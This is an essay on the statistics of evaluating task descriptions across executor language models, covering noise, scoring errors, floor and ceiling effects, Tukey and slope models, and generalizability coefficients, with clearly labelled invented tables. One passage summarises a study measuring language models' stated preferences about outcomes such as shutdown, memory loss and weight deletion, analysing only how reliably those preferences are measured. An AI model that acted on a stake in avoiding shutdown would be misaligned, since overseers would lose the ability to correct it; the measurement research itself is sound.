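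Testing two models on the same questions can make the difference between their scores less noisy. If each model had its own set of questions, the variance of that difference would be about 2p(1 − p)/n. Wang found about half that variance on many tests where both models got the same questions. The reduction was smaller, almost a third, in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions. The standard error of a difference was 0.0157 when the analysis accounted only for each question's subject and 0.0130 when it accounted for the question itself.

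Using the same questions and averaging repeated runs can make small differences much easier to detect. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, and Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for significance if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. When the analysis compares them question by question and averages over runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. A pairing effect between description and executor is a difference between two such differences, so even more of the noise from the questions cancels.

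### An invented example

The scores in this table are invented. Three descriptions go to three executors, all with the same 100 items and one run.

| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Executor 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 82 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| Description B | 67 | 63 | 50 | 60 |
| Description C | 61 | 51 | 44 | 52 |
| Mean | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The residuals are +4, −2 and −2 for A, −3, +3 and 0 for B, and −1, −1 and +2 for C. Their squares add up to 48. With 4 degrees of freedom, MS_DE is 12, so a typical pairing effect appears to be √12, or about 3.5 points.

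The average of p(1 − p) over the nine cells is about 0.23. For 100 items, this gives a binomial variance of 0.0023, or 23 in squared percentage points. Someone who subtracted 23 from 12 would get −11 and conclude that there was no sign of a pairing effect.

Suppose that the 900 individual answers, together with a second run, show that the 0.23 is made up as follows:

| Component | Variance of one answer | Part of the residual? |
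|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.09 | No |
| Description × item | 0.02 | No |
| Executor × item | 0.04 | No |
| Description × executor × item | 0.03 | Yes |
| Run | 0.05 | Yes |

Only the last two components add noise to the residual. Dividing their sum, 0.08, by the 100 items gives 0.0008, or 8 squared points. Noise therefore makes up two-thirds of the apparent interaction variance of 12. Subtracting it gives an estimate of 4 for σ²_DE, so a typical pairing effect is 2 points.

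One run is enough for this result, because its individual answers give the sum of 0.08 and the subtraction needs only that sum. The second run only shows how much of the sum would go away with further runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of AI agents, where separating the highest-order interaction from run noise takes repeated runs and ideally repeated grading.

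The remaining 4 is still uncertain, because a residual mean square of 12 or more would turn up about one time in five even if there were no pairing effect.

### What each kind of repetition removes

The next table uses the same invented components to show how much noise remains in the residual under different designs, in squared percentage points.

| Items | Runs | From description × executor × item | From runs | Total |
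|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

More runs shrink only the run noise, so with 100 items the total cannot fall below 3. More items shrink both parts, even if the executor answers each item only once. With 200 answers per pair, using 200 items once is better than using 100 items twice. Extra runs make sense when good items are scarce. Only averaging over more executors can reduce σ²_DE itself.

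A researcher who estimated the noise from repeated runs alone would subtract 5 from the 12 and report an interaction of 7. But 3 of that 7 would come from the particular 100 items used, and a new set would give a different pattern. Getting the same scores when a test is repeated on the same items is therefore weak evidence of a real pairing effect.

If all the test words are animal names, an executor may do well with a description only on animal names. This adds a term to the score for the combination of description, executor and source. A second item set from a different source removes that term, but more animal names don't shrink it. Items from one source can also be so similar that they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations of questions that came in related groups, the true standard error of a model's score was on average about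 1.4 to 2.1 times what the usual formula gave.

A second set also allows a check that needs no subtraction. You can calculate the residuals separately for each set, multiply the two residuals for each pair, add up the products and divide by the degrees of freedom. The expected result is σ²_DE, because a lasting pairing effect tends to have the same sign in both tables, while the products of independent noise average out to zero. The estimate can be far off when the tables are small.

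### How much varies within a cell

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the variation between runs directly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. All the prompts asked for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response, a measure they call fluency.

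| | Interaction | Within a cell | Noise in the residual with one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 12.07% | 10.56% | 47% |
| Fluency | 10.8% | 33.70% | 76% |

The first two columns are shares of the total variance, and prompts and models account for the rest. The interaction share for fluency is the total minus the published shares. The last column is a new calculation for one response per pair, in which case almost half of the apparent interaction in originality and about three-quarters of it in fluency would have been noise. Averaging 100 responses per pair cuts the noise variance to a hundredth, so nearly all of the interaction that remains is real for this task.

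Haase and colleagues warn that unmeasured sampling variance gets absorbed into the other components and makes the prompt and model effects look larger than they are. This is true of η² and of any direct comparison between two prompts' scores. The variance components for prompts and models don't have this bias, and the unmeasured noise inflates the interaction component instead.

These shares probably don't carry over to tasks with one right answer, which leave less room for variation. The experiment also used only one object, so it can't show whether the same pairings would do well with another, such as a brick. Haase and colleagues note that their within-cell share may include variation from changes in server load or model version as well as from sampling. Each originality score was an average over about 48 ideas, so scores for single ideas would vary more.

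### Scoring errors that repeat

Some scoring errors look like pairing effects, and more runs won't remove them. If the expected answer is "cats" and an executor writes "The plural is cats", an exact-match check marks it wrong. If the executor writes full sentences in response to only one description, the error lowers only that pairing's score. Habits of this kind are common. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 36 models and reports that whether outputs have the expected format depends strongly on the model's size and family and on the type of task.

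Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they first scored the open models by the option each model gave the highest probability. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between templates in how they ranked the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. All the models decoded greedily, so repeated runs with the first scoring method would have shown much the same variation, and the three-facet model would have counted most of it as σ²_DE.

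A judge model can make mistakes too, but human annotators also found that correctness changed little between templates. On mathematics problems, where the scoring rules recognized equivalent expressions, the rules and the judge gave almost the same results, so a judge isn't always necessary.

The rule that extracts an answer from the text can matter just as much. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved outputs and got accuracies of 55, 88 and 90%. A limit on output length can also lower accuracy. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of the answers were cut off and accuracy was 52%, compared with 93% at 1,024 tokens. A description that leads one executor to reason at length could fail with that executor only because its answers are cut off.

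*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, checked all 80 of its combinations of model, dataset and condition for such failures. In 45 of them, the software found an answer in fewer than 95% of the uncompressed outputs. It found answers more often in shorter outputs, so some models seemed to improve with compression when only the extraction had improved. The study does not report gains for those 45 combinations.

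Averaging more answers will not help with these errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends reporting how the result changes under other scoring methods. This requires no new runs if the researcher has saved the outputs. If a large residual disappears under a second reasonable scoring rule, it came from the scoring. Whether to discount it depends on how the description will be used, since a program that needs a one-word answer can make little use of a sentence.

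## Can floors, ceilings and the choice of scale create an interaction?

An interaction that remains after a researcher has subtracted the noise and checked the scoring rules may still have nothing to do with any particular pairing. OPT, for example, was poor at the mathematics tasks with every prompt, and this showed up as interaction. The same happens at the top of the scale, where an executor that solves nearly everything scores close to 100% with both good and bad descriptions. Scores can vary much between descriptions only for executors in between.

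### An invented case without special pairings

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. If an executor is right with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.73 has log-odds of about 1, and 0.98 has log-odds of about 4.

In this invented example, description A adds 1 to the log-odds and description B subtracts 1, whichever executor reads them. The log-odds start at −3 for the weak executor, 0 for the middling one and +3 for the strong one.

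| | Weak executor | Middling executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description A, log-odds | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Description B, log-odds | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Description A, accuracy (%) | 12 | 73 | 98 |
| Description B, accuracy (%) | 2 | 27 | 88 |

A leads by 2 in log-odds with every executor, so there is no interaction on that scale. In accuracy, its lead is 10 points with the weak executor, 46 with the middling one and 10 with the strong one. Applying the mean-square formulas to the accuracies gives a component of 173 for descriptions and 217 for interaction. Someone who read only those two numbers would conclude that the pairing matters more than the description, even though we built the table without any special pairings.

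Switching from accuracy to log-odds can also create an interaction. If two descriptions score 90% and 80% with one executor and 60% and 50% with another, the gap is 10 points both times, so there is no interaction in accuracy. In log-odds, the gap is 0.81 with the first executor and 0.41 with the second, so the better description helps the first executor twice as much.

### Which scale to use

Psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1970s, because they often measure memory by the share of words that people recall. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that a result about response probabilities is interesting only if it reflects something about an underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. To interpret an interaction, a researcher must therefore say how the probability depends on that quantity. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in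 which two influences add up in memory strength but interact in the probability of recall.

An interaction can still depend on the choice of scale when a model estimates the underlying quantity. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* gives the example of a model that converts reaction times and errors into a speed of processing. If older adults slow down more than adolescents when the letters are hard to see, that is an interaction only on the scale of processing speed, and someone could reasonably prefer another scale.

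The right scale for scoring task descriptions depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a prompt cares about the number of correct answers, so accuracy is the right scale for that decision. To the company, 46 extra correct answers in a hundred are worth more than 10, regardless of the change in log-odds. Accuracy is less reliable for judging whether an executor reads a description differently from other executors, because it also depends on how close the executor is to a floor or ceiling.

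Pharmacologists have a similar problem when they test whether two drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default scale for measurements with a lower and an upper limit. It adds that the choice of scale changes the hypothesis under test, and recommends reporting results on two or more scales if the right one is uncertain. Reporting on several scales seems sensible for score matrices too, since it adds only a few minutes of computation.

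### The logistic mixed model

The simplest way to use log-odds is to convert each cell's accuracy and repeat the analysis of variance. This works badly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. With 100 items, the standard error of a cell's log-odds is about 0.2 at an accuracy of 50% but 0.7 at 2%. If the executor gets nothing right, the log-odds are minus infinity.

A logistic mixed model uses the individual answers instead. For description d, executor e and item i, let P_dei be the probability of a correct answer. The model is

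log[ P_dei / (1 − P_dei) ] = μ + D_d + E_e + I_i + (DE)_de + (DI)_di + (EI)_ei

The letters have the same meaning as in the previous section, but each effect is now in log-odds. "Mixed" means that the model combines a fixed quantity, μ, with random effects. There is no error term because the model treats each answer as a random draw with probability P_dei, which already accounts for chance. Unlike analysis of variance, the model never predicts an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of how people perceive symmetry, illustrates the problem with a mean accuracy of 90% whose confidence interval runs from 65 to 115%.

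The variance components are in squared log-odds. If σ²_D is 1, a description one standard deviation better than average multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 for any given executor and item. If σ²_DE is 0.25, a typical pairing effect multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6. Each component's share of the total depends on whether the total includes the variance of a single answer. Some researchers add π²/3, or about 3.3, for this, because that is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. Others leave it out, which makes every share larger.

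The model can't recover information that the test never collected. If an executor gets 0 out of 100 items right, its true accuracy might be 3% or 0.01%, which are almost 6 apart in log-odds. Two descriptions could therefore differ enormously with that executor and still both score 0. Such scores also make effects hard to estimate. In *The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers' referential expressions*, speakers never repeated a noun phrase in one of the conditions, so the ordinary estimates grew towards infinity. The researchers switched to a Bayesian version, which keeps the estimates finite by assuming in advance that enormous effects are unlikely. The estimate for such a cell then comes largely from that assumption. Testing a weak executor on easier items, or a strong one on harder items, would help more.

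On questions with four options, an executor that understands nothing still gets about 25% right by guessing, but the logistic model has a floor of zero. If the weak executor in the invented table guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracies rise from 12% and 2% to 34% and 26%, and the gap in log-odds between A and B falls from 2 to 0.4. The strong executor's gap stays close to 2, so the floor has again produced an interaction, this time in log-odds. Test designers handle this by adding a guessing parameter to the model, which takes a lot of data to estimate well.

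### When executors keep the order and when they reverse it

Changing the scale removes some interactions but not others. In the first invented table, description A scored 90 and 70 with two executors, and B scored 80 and 40. A is better with both executors, and executor 1 is better with both descriptions. In a 2 × 2 table like this, some way of stretching the scale will always make the gap between the descriptions the same for both executors. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such interactions removable and warn that they don't allow clear conclusions about psychological processes. In larger tables, there isn't always a scale that makes all the gaps equal, even if no order reverses.

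Now suppose A scores 90 with executor 1 and 50 with executor 2, while B scores 80 and 60. A change of scale can stretch or shrink the gaps, but A still scores higher with executor 1 and B with executor 2, so the interaction remains. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains both cases in terms of measurement theory. Geneticists ask the same question about genes and environments, and *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, which is an interaction on any scale.

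Plant breeders test many varieties of a crop in many places and have to recommend one. *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data* (Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk, 2013) describes how the differences between varieties can grow (divergence), shrink (convergence) or change sign (crossover) from one environment to another. It considers crossover the most important for breeders, because the best variety then depends on the environment. For task descriptions, a crossover means that the best wording depends on the executor, while an interaction that keeps the order only changes how much a researcher gains from the better wording.

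A reversal can also happen by chance. Two equally good descriptions will swap places about half the time, so reversals need checking on new items too.

### Tukey's test and executor slopes

If a floor or a ceiling causes the interaction, it should leave a recognizable pattern. Weak executors near the floor will shrink all differences between descriptions, so the differences will grow with the executor's mean score. Near a ceiling they will shrink as the mean rises. John Tukey proposed a test for such patterns in 1949. As Song, in *Two-Factor Studies with One Case per Treatment*, sets it out, the test assumes that the interaction is proportional to the product of the two main effects:

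y_de = μ + D_d + E_e + θ · D_d · E_e + ε_de

The single number θ describes the whole interaction. A positive θ means that differences between descriptions grow with the strength of the executor. To estimate it, multiply each score by its description effect and its executor effect, add up the products and divide by (Σ D_d²)(Σ E_e²). The part of the interaction sum of squares that this pattern explains is

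SS_Tukey = θ² · (Σ D_d²) · (Σ E_e²)

It uses one degree of freedom, and the test compares it with the mean square of what is left. The test works even with one score per cell, but only for this kind of interaction. *Modification of Tukey's additivity test* finds in simulations that the test has very low power against more general interactions. For example, in the invented table with weak, middling and strong executors, the differences between A and B first grow and then shrink, so θ is exactly zero and Tukey's test does not detect the interaction.

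A more flexible model gives each executor its own slope:

y_de = μ + E_e + b_e · D_d + ε_de

The slopes average 1. An executor with a slope of 2 doubles the usual differences between descriptions, and one with a slope of 0 scores the same with all of them. Tukey's model is the special case in which the slope depends only on the executor's mean, b_e = 1 + θ · E_e. Four executors have three free slopes, so this pattern uses three degrees of freedom. The model needs at least three descriptions, because with two the slopes fit any table perfectly. If all slopes are positive, the predicted order of descriptions is the same for every executor.

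Crop scientists use a mirror image of this model in which each variety has a slope and mean yield measures the quality of each environment. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, traces the method to Yates and Cochran in 1938. Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk apply it to 211 families of maize grown in eight environments that differed in water and nitrogen. The slopes explained 28% of the sum of squares left after the main effects (230 of 813), about twice what they would explain in pure noise. Some families did relatively well in poor conditions but hardly benefited from good ones.

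We can also estimate both sets of numbers from the data. Mandel (1971), in *A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data*, wrote the interaction as a sum of products, each multiplying a number for the row by a number for the column. The first product explains as much of the interaction as any single product can, the second explains as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Crop scientists call this the additive main effects and multiplicative interaction (AMMI) model. In the maize data, the first two products together explained 415 of the 813.

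This method picks the best-fitting pattern, so it will also find one in noise. Mandel measured the effect by generating 625 tables of random numbers for each of many table sizes. In a 4 × 4 table, the interaction has 9 degrees of freedom, and the first product accounted for 6.71 of them on average. It therefore "explained" about 75% of an interaction that was only noise.

### Slopes as discrimination

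Test designers have long had a name for such slopes. In item response theory, which models the probability that a person with a given ability answers a given question correctly, a question's discrimination is how steeply that probability rises with ability. Put descriptions in the place of people and executors in the place of questions, and a common version of the model becomes

log[ P_de / (1 − P_de) ] = a_e · (θ_d − b_e)

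Here θ_d is the quality of the description (not the θ in Tukey's test), b_e is how good a description must be for executor e to get half the answers right, and a_e is the executor's discrimination. This is the slope model in log-odds. If all executors have the same discrimination, the log-odds are additive, as in the invented table. An ordinary logistic mixed model has no slopes, so it counts differences in discrimination as interaction.

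Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a related model to language models that rate texts. They give each judge several versions of the same rating prompt, with added typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Each version gets its own discrimination and its own thresholds between ratings, while the quality of a text stays the same across versions. They reject a simpler model with equal discriminations because some prompts may be more sensitive than others. They also warn against comparing discriminations between judges that use the scale differently. If one judge uses ratings from 1 to 5 and another uses only 3 to 5, the second judge's ratings contain no information about the lower thresholds. The second judge compresses into three ratings the differences in quality that the first spreads over five, much as a floor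 compresses differences in accuracy.

### The iPrompt table again

We first convert the sixteen accuracies in Singh and colleagues' table of four prompts and four models to log-odds, then repeat the split. This calculation and the ones that follow are new.

| Source | Share in accuracy | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 42% | 42% |
| Executor | 33% | 35% |
| Residual | 26% | 23% |

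The residual's share hardly changes, so the limits of the scale seem to explain little of it. But this may overstate the effect of the pairings. Each cell is an average over ten tasks, and a model that gets five completely right and five completely wrong averages 50%, which is far from both limits even though every task is at one of them. Converting averages to log-odds can't correct for this. A logistic mixed model of the individual answers, with a term for the task, could correct for it as far as the scores allow, but the published table doesn't contain the data it needs.

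The interaction sum of squares was 1,473. The table shows how much of it each multiplicative pattern explains, and how much the same pattern would explain on average if the residuals were pure noise.

| Pattern | In accuracy | In log-odds | In pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey's product of main effects | 747 (51%) | 26% | 11% |
| A slope for each executor | 1,188 (81%) | 71% | 33% |
| Mandel's first product | 1,402 (95%) | 94% | 75% |

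When scores are measured in accuracy, half of the interaction arises because the prompts' scores differ more with better executors (Tukey's test, p ≈ 0.02). In log-odds, this pattern explains only a quarter of the interaction (p ≈ 0.13), so this part of it depends on the scale. These p-values are rough because, as Kubinger, Moder and Šimeček note, the known tests assume normally distributed scores and fixed factors, whereas here the scores are percentages and the executors represent a larger set.

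The executors' slopes show what Tukey's pattern misses.

| Executor | Mean accuracy (%) | Slope from Tukey's pattern | Own slope, accuracy | Own slope, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.9 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| OPT | 14.8 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-NeoX | 40.6 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| GPT-3 | 51.8 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 1.02 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX have almost the same mean accuracy, so under Tukey's pattern their slopes would have to be almost the same too. Their actual slopes are far apart, even in log-odds. GPT-NeoX loses far more than GPT-J when the prompt gets worse, and neither floors nor ceilings explain this. OPT is so insensitive to prompt quality that testing prompts on it would reveal little about which is better.

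Removing the slopes leaves 285 of the 1,473, with 6 degrees of freedom. A typical residual is then about 7 points of accuracy instead of 13, and some of that must be noise. The slopes probably fit a little too well, because each executor's own scores make up a quarter of the means that define the description effects.

The table also contains a reversal. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3 all do best with the correct prompt, followed by iPrompt's description and then AutoPrompt's strings. OPT does worst with the correct prompt, scoring 12.7, compared with 19.3 with iPrompt and 18.9 with AutoPrompt. Neither a positive slope nor a change of scale can produce this order. The reversal is weak evidence, though, because all of OPT's scores are low, a few answers could account for the difference, and one of the numbers may be a misprint. The paper prints 18.9 in bold as OPT's best score although 19.3 is higher.

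### What to call an idiosyncratic pairing

If a weak executor gains little from any good description, that one fact explains its scores with all of them and would let us predict its scores with descriptions it has never seen. It therefore seems odd to call the executor badly suited to each description. It makes more sense to reserve "idiosyncratic pairing" for a score that we could not predict from the description's general quality, the executor's strength and the executor's sensitivity to description quality. The deviation from the predicted score should appear in log-odds as well as in accuracy, and it should reappear with new test items.

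By this definition, the two largest candidates in the iPrompt table both involve AutoPrompt's strings. GPT-J scores about 6 points more with them than its slope predicts, and GPT-NeoX about 7 points less. GPT-J's advantage plausibly arises because AutoPrompt used GPT-J's gradients to choose the words. But the table has only one score per cell, so either deviation could be noise.

The part of the interaction that the narrower definition leaves out still matters. Someone who tests descriptions on GPT-NeoX will see differences almost twice as large as the average over the four executors, and someone who tests them on OPT will see almost none. If neither knows their executor's slope, they will disagree about how much the wording matters, even if they agree on which wording is best.

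## How many executors does a dependable score need?

Averaging a description's scores over several executors reduces the effect of any one executor's slope or quirks. The number of executors needed depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing between two wordings only needs their order to stay the same with other executors. Promising that a wording gets 80% of the answers right is harder, because the score itself then has to stay the same.

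### Relative and absolute error

Suppose that n randomly drawn executors run every description and we average the scores. Description d's average is then

ȳ_d = μ + D_d + (average of E_e) + (average of (DE)_de)

We want to know μ + D_d, the average score the description would get over all the executors of interest. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls this the universe score and distinguishes two kinds of error. The absolute error is the average we got from n executors minus the universe score. It includes both the executor effects and the interactions, so its variance is (σ²_E + σ²_DE)/n.

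The relative error concerns only how a description compares with the others. Every description had the same executors, so the executor effects cancel and only the description-executor interactions remain, with a variance of σ²_DE/n.

Each error has its own coefficient:

Eρ² = σ²_D / (σ²_D + σ²_DE/n)

Φ = σ²_D / (σ²_D + (σ²_E + σ²_DE)/n)

Eρ², the generalizability coefficient, is for ranking descriptions. It is roughly the expected correlation between the descriptions' average scores from two separate random sets of n executors. Φ, the dependability coefficient, is for absolute scores. Both range from 0 to 1, and Φ is never higher than Eρ² because it includes an extra source of error.

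In Singh and colleagues' table of four prompts and four models, the variance components were 263 for descriptions, 205 for executors and 164 for the residual. The residual has to stand in for σ²_DE, the component for the description-executor pairing.

| Executors | Eρ² (ranking) | Φ (absolute score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
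| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Adding a second executor improves a score's dependability more than adding any later one. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found the same for human and AI essay raters. With two writing tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

We solve the formulas for n to find how many executors a target requires. With a target of 0.8, n must be at least 4 · σ²_DE/σ²_D for ranking, which is about 2.5 here, so three executors are enough. For absolute scores, n must be at least 4 · (σ²_E + σ²_DE)/σ²_D, which is about 5.6, so we need six.

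The target is a convention. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), in which several raters score a set of language models, treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 as adequate for decisions about groups. One of its scales, for safety calibration, reached only 0.60. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on that scale, so there was little variance between them, even though the raters disagreed little.

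The same thing happens when the descriptions are all about equally good. Without the "no prompt" row in Singh and colleagues' table, σ²_D is only 102, and a coefficient of 0.8 requires seven executors for ranking and nineteen for absolute scores. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the executors disagree, or that the descriptions are too similar for their order to matter much.

A large executor effect can keep Φ low even after a lot of averaging. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate 189 interviews for symptoms of depression, using several wordings and answer formats. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. Φ was 0.11 for a single model, wording and format, and averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three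 formats raised it only to 0.53.

Much of the disagreement was about the overall level of the scores. Two raters of reasonable accuracy disagreed about an average of 40% of the participants when they applied the same cut-off, but similar raters disagreed about only 18% when each had to select the same number of people.

### When papers use different executors

Suppose one paper tests description A on n executors and another paper tests B on n different ones. The difference between the two averages now includes the difference between the two sets of executors, and its error variance is

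2 · (σ²_E + σ²_DE)/n

This is twice the variance of the absolute error, so a ranking across papers is only as reliable as an absolute score. With one executor per paper, the coefficient in our example is 0.42 instead of 0.62.

The problem is smaller if the papers share some of their executors. When a fraction s of each paper's executors also appears in the other paper, σ²_E in the formula shrinks to (1 − s) · σ²_E. Employers have a similar problem when employees have partly different raters. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* proposes a reliability coefficient, G(q,k), that works whether the sets of raters overlap fully, partly or not at all. In its simulations, the estimates were at least as precise as those of the usual coefficients, and the advantage grew with the size of the raters' main effect.

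Reporting each score relative to a baseline description that both papers ran removes the executor effect, but it adds the baseline's interactions with both sets of executors, so the error variance becomes 4 · σ²_DE/n. This is an improvement only if σ²_E is larger than σ²_DE. With the components of our example and one executor per paper, the variance falls from about 738 to 655, which hardly justifies the extra work. Rerunning the other paper's descriptions on one's own executors is better, and it is usually easy because descriptions are short texts.

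### The probability of a wrong ranking

A coefficient of 0.62 doesn't say how often a single executor will put two descriptions in the wrong order. To work this out, suppose that A is truly better than B by Δ points, meaning that D_A − D_B = Δ. With executor e, and ignoring noise for now, the difference between their scores is

y_Ae − y_Be = Δ + (DE)_Ae − (DE)_Be

The executor effect has cancelled. The two interactions are independent and each has variance σ²_DE, so their difference has variance 2σ²_DE. The ranking is wrong if the whole expression is negative. If the interactions are normally distributed, the probability of this is

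P(wrong) = F( −Δ / √(2σ²_DE) )

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an average over n executors, σ²_DE/n replaces σ²_DE. If A and B go to different executors, σ²_E + σ²_DE replaces it. The next table uses the components of our example, again with the residual in place of σ²_DE.

| True gap (points) | Same single executor | Same four executors | A different executor for each |
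|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 29% | 43% |
| 10 | 29% | 13% | 36% |
| 20 | 13% | 1% | 23% |
| 30 | 5% | under 0.1% | 13% |

When two descriptions differ by 5 points, a test on one executor is only slightly more likely than a coin toss to rank them correctly. If effects are normally distributed, the probability of ranking two randomly chosen descriptions in the wrong order is arccos(√Eρ²)/π, which is 15% even at the conventional target of Eρ² = 0.8.

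We can check the formula against the table it came from. Four prompts make six pairs, and four executors rank each pair, which gives 24 rankings. If we take the gaps between the prompts' averages as the true gaps, the formula predicts about 3.5 wrong rankings. The table has two, both with OPT. The formula probably predicts too many because part of the interaction comes from differences in slope, which don't reverse the order when all the slopes are positive. For the same reason, Eρ² can understate how stable a ranking is.

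The same variance gives the smallest difference a study can reliably detect. Anand calculates this as 1.96 · √(2σ²_δ), where σ²_δ is the variance of the relative error. In our example, that is 35 points with one executor and 18 with four. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat models, Anand estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with one judge model and 30 questions. Seventeen improvements that other papers had reported on MT-Bench were all smaller, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. Some of those improvements may well be real, but scores from a single judge aren't enough to establish that.

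### The dependence ratio

It is useful to have a number for how much of an apparent difference between descriptions depends on the executor. The dependence ratio is

σ²_DE / (σ²_DE + σ²_D)

For one executor, Eρ² is σ²_D / (σ²_D + σ²_DE). The dependence ratio is σ²_DE / (σ²_D + σ²_DE), so it equals 1 − Eρ². It is 0.38 in our example.

If the ratio is R, a ranking needs at least 4R/(1 − R) executors to reach 0.8. That means one executor for a ratio of 0.2, four for 0.5, 16 for 0.8 and 36 for 0.9.

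Adding test items does not change the ratio if it uses the interaction without noise, so with a single executor, Eρ² cannot exceed 1 − R however many items the test has. Anand found this limit to be 0.60 for MT-Bench with a panel of nine judges. By the formula above, three judges would then be enough to reach 0.8 if the questions were unlimited. With 30 questions it takes 25 judges, because so few questions cause an error that more judges can't remove. These numbers depend heavily on the panel. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit was 0.798 and five judges were enough.

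Changing the scoring method can reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number fell from 18 to 3 on matched data. In a small experiment with 11 systems, asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986. It also introduced a bias, since an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. For task descriptions too, it makes sense to fix a bad scoring rule before adding executors.

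The dependence ratio can be very high. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) measured eight language models' preferences among 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Each model was tested with five instruments, which are different prompt formats for eliciting a preference, with five repeats. In one instrument the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it gives the rate at which it would trade one for the other.

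Here models take the place of descriptions, and instruments that of executors. The object of measurement is a model's whole pattern of preferences over the outcomes, so each component involves one more factor, the outcome. The interaction of model and outcome, which is the part of the pattern that stays the same across instruments, had a variance of 0.028. The three-way interaction of model, instrument and outcome, which is the part that changes with the instrument, had a variance of 0.196. The three-way version of the dependence ratio is therefore 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028), or 0.876 with unrounded figures.

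Errors in the estimates could have produced some of this, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all instruments reflected the same preferences. Without such errors the ratio would have been zero in these simulations, but it averaged 0.278, and 95% of the simulated values were below 0.365. The ratio from the real data is far above that range, and it stayed between 0.813 and 0.934 when any one instrument was left out.

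The generalizability coefficient was 0.051 with one instrument and one repeat, and 0.348 with five of each. Doubling the five repeats would raise the 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. With one instrument, even unlimited repeats could not raise the coefficient above 0.124 (1 − 0.876).

The ratio varies widely between outcomes. In separate two-way analyses, it was 0.235 for human oversight and 0.873 for shutdown. It was 1 for four outcomes, including deleting a model's weights, but only because the estimated variance between models was negative and Hung set it to zero.

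The study has three weaknesses. The main analysis covers only five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too many answers that could not be scored. Two of the instruments are almost the same, and their average results correlate at 0.99. Hung had to standardize the scores for each pair of model and instrument because the instruments use different units. This removes all differences in overall level, so the data can't be used to estimate how dependable absolute scores would be.

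### Spending a fixed budget

In generalizability theory, the study that estimates the variance components is the G study. The D study (D for "decision") is a calculation that uses those components to predict how well other designs would work. Its main rule is simple: divide each component by the number of executors, items or runs that the design averages over, for every one of these that the component involves. The relative error variance for n_E executors, n_I items and n_R runs is then

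σ²_δ = σ²_DE/n_E + σ²_DI/n_I + σ²_DEI/(n_E · n_I) + σ²_ε/(n_E · n_I · n_R)

For absolute scores, we would add σ²_E/n_E, σ²_I/n_I and σ²_EI/(n_E · n_I).

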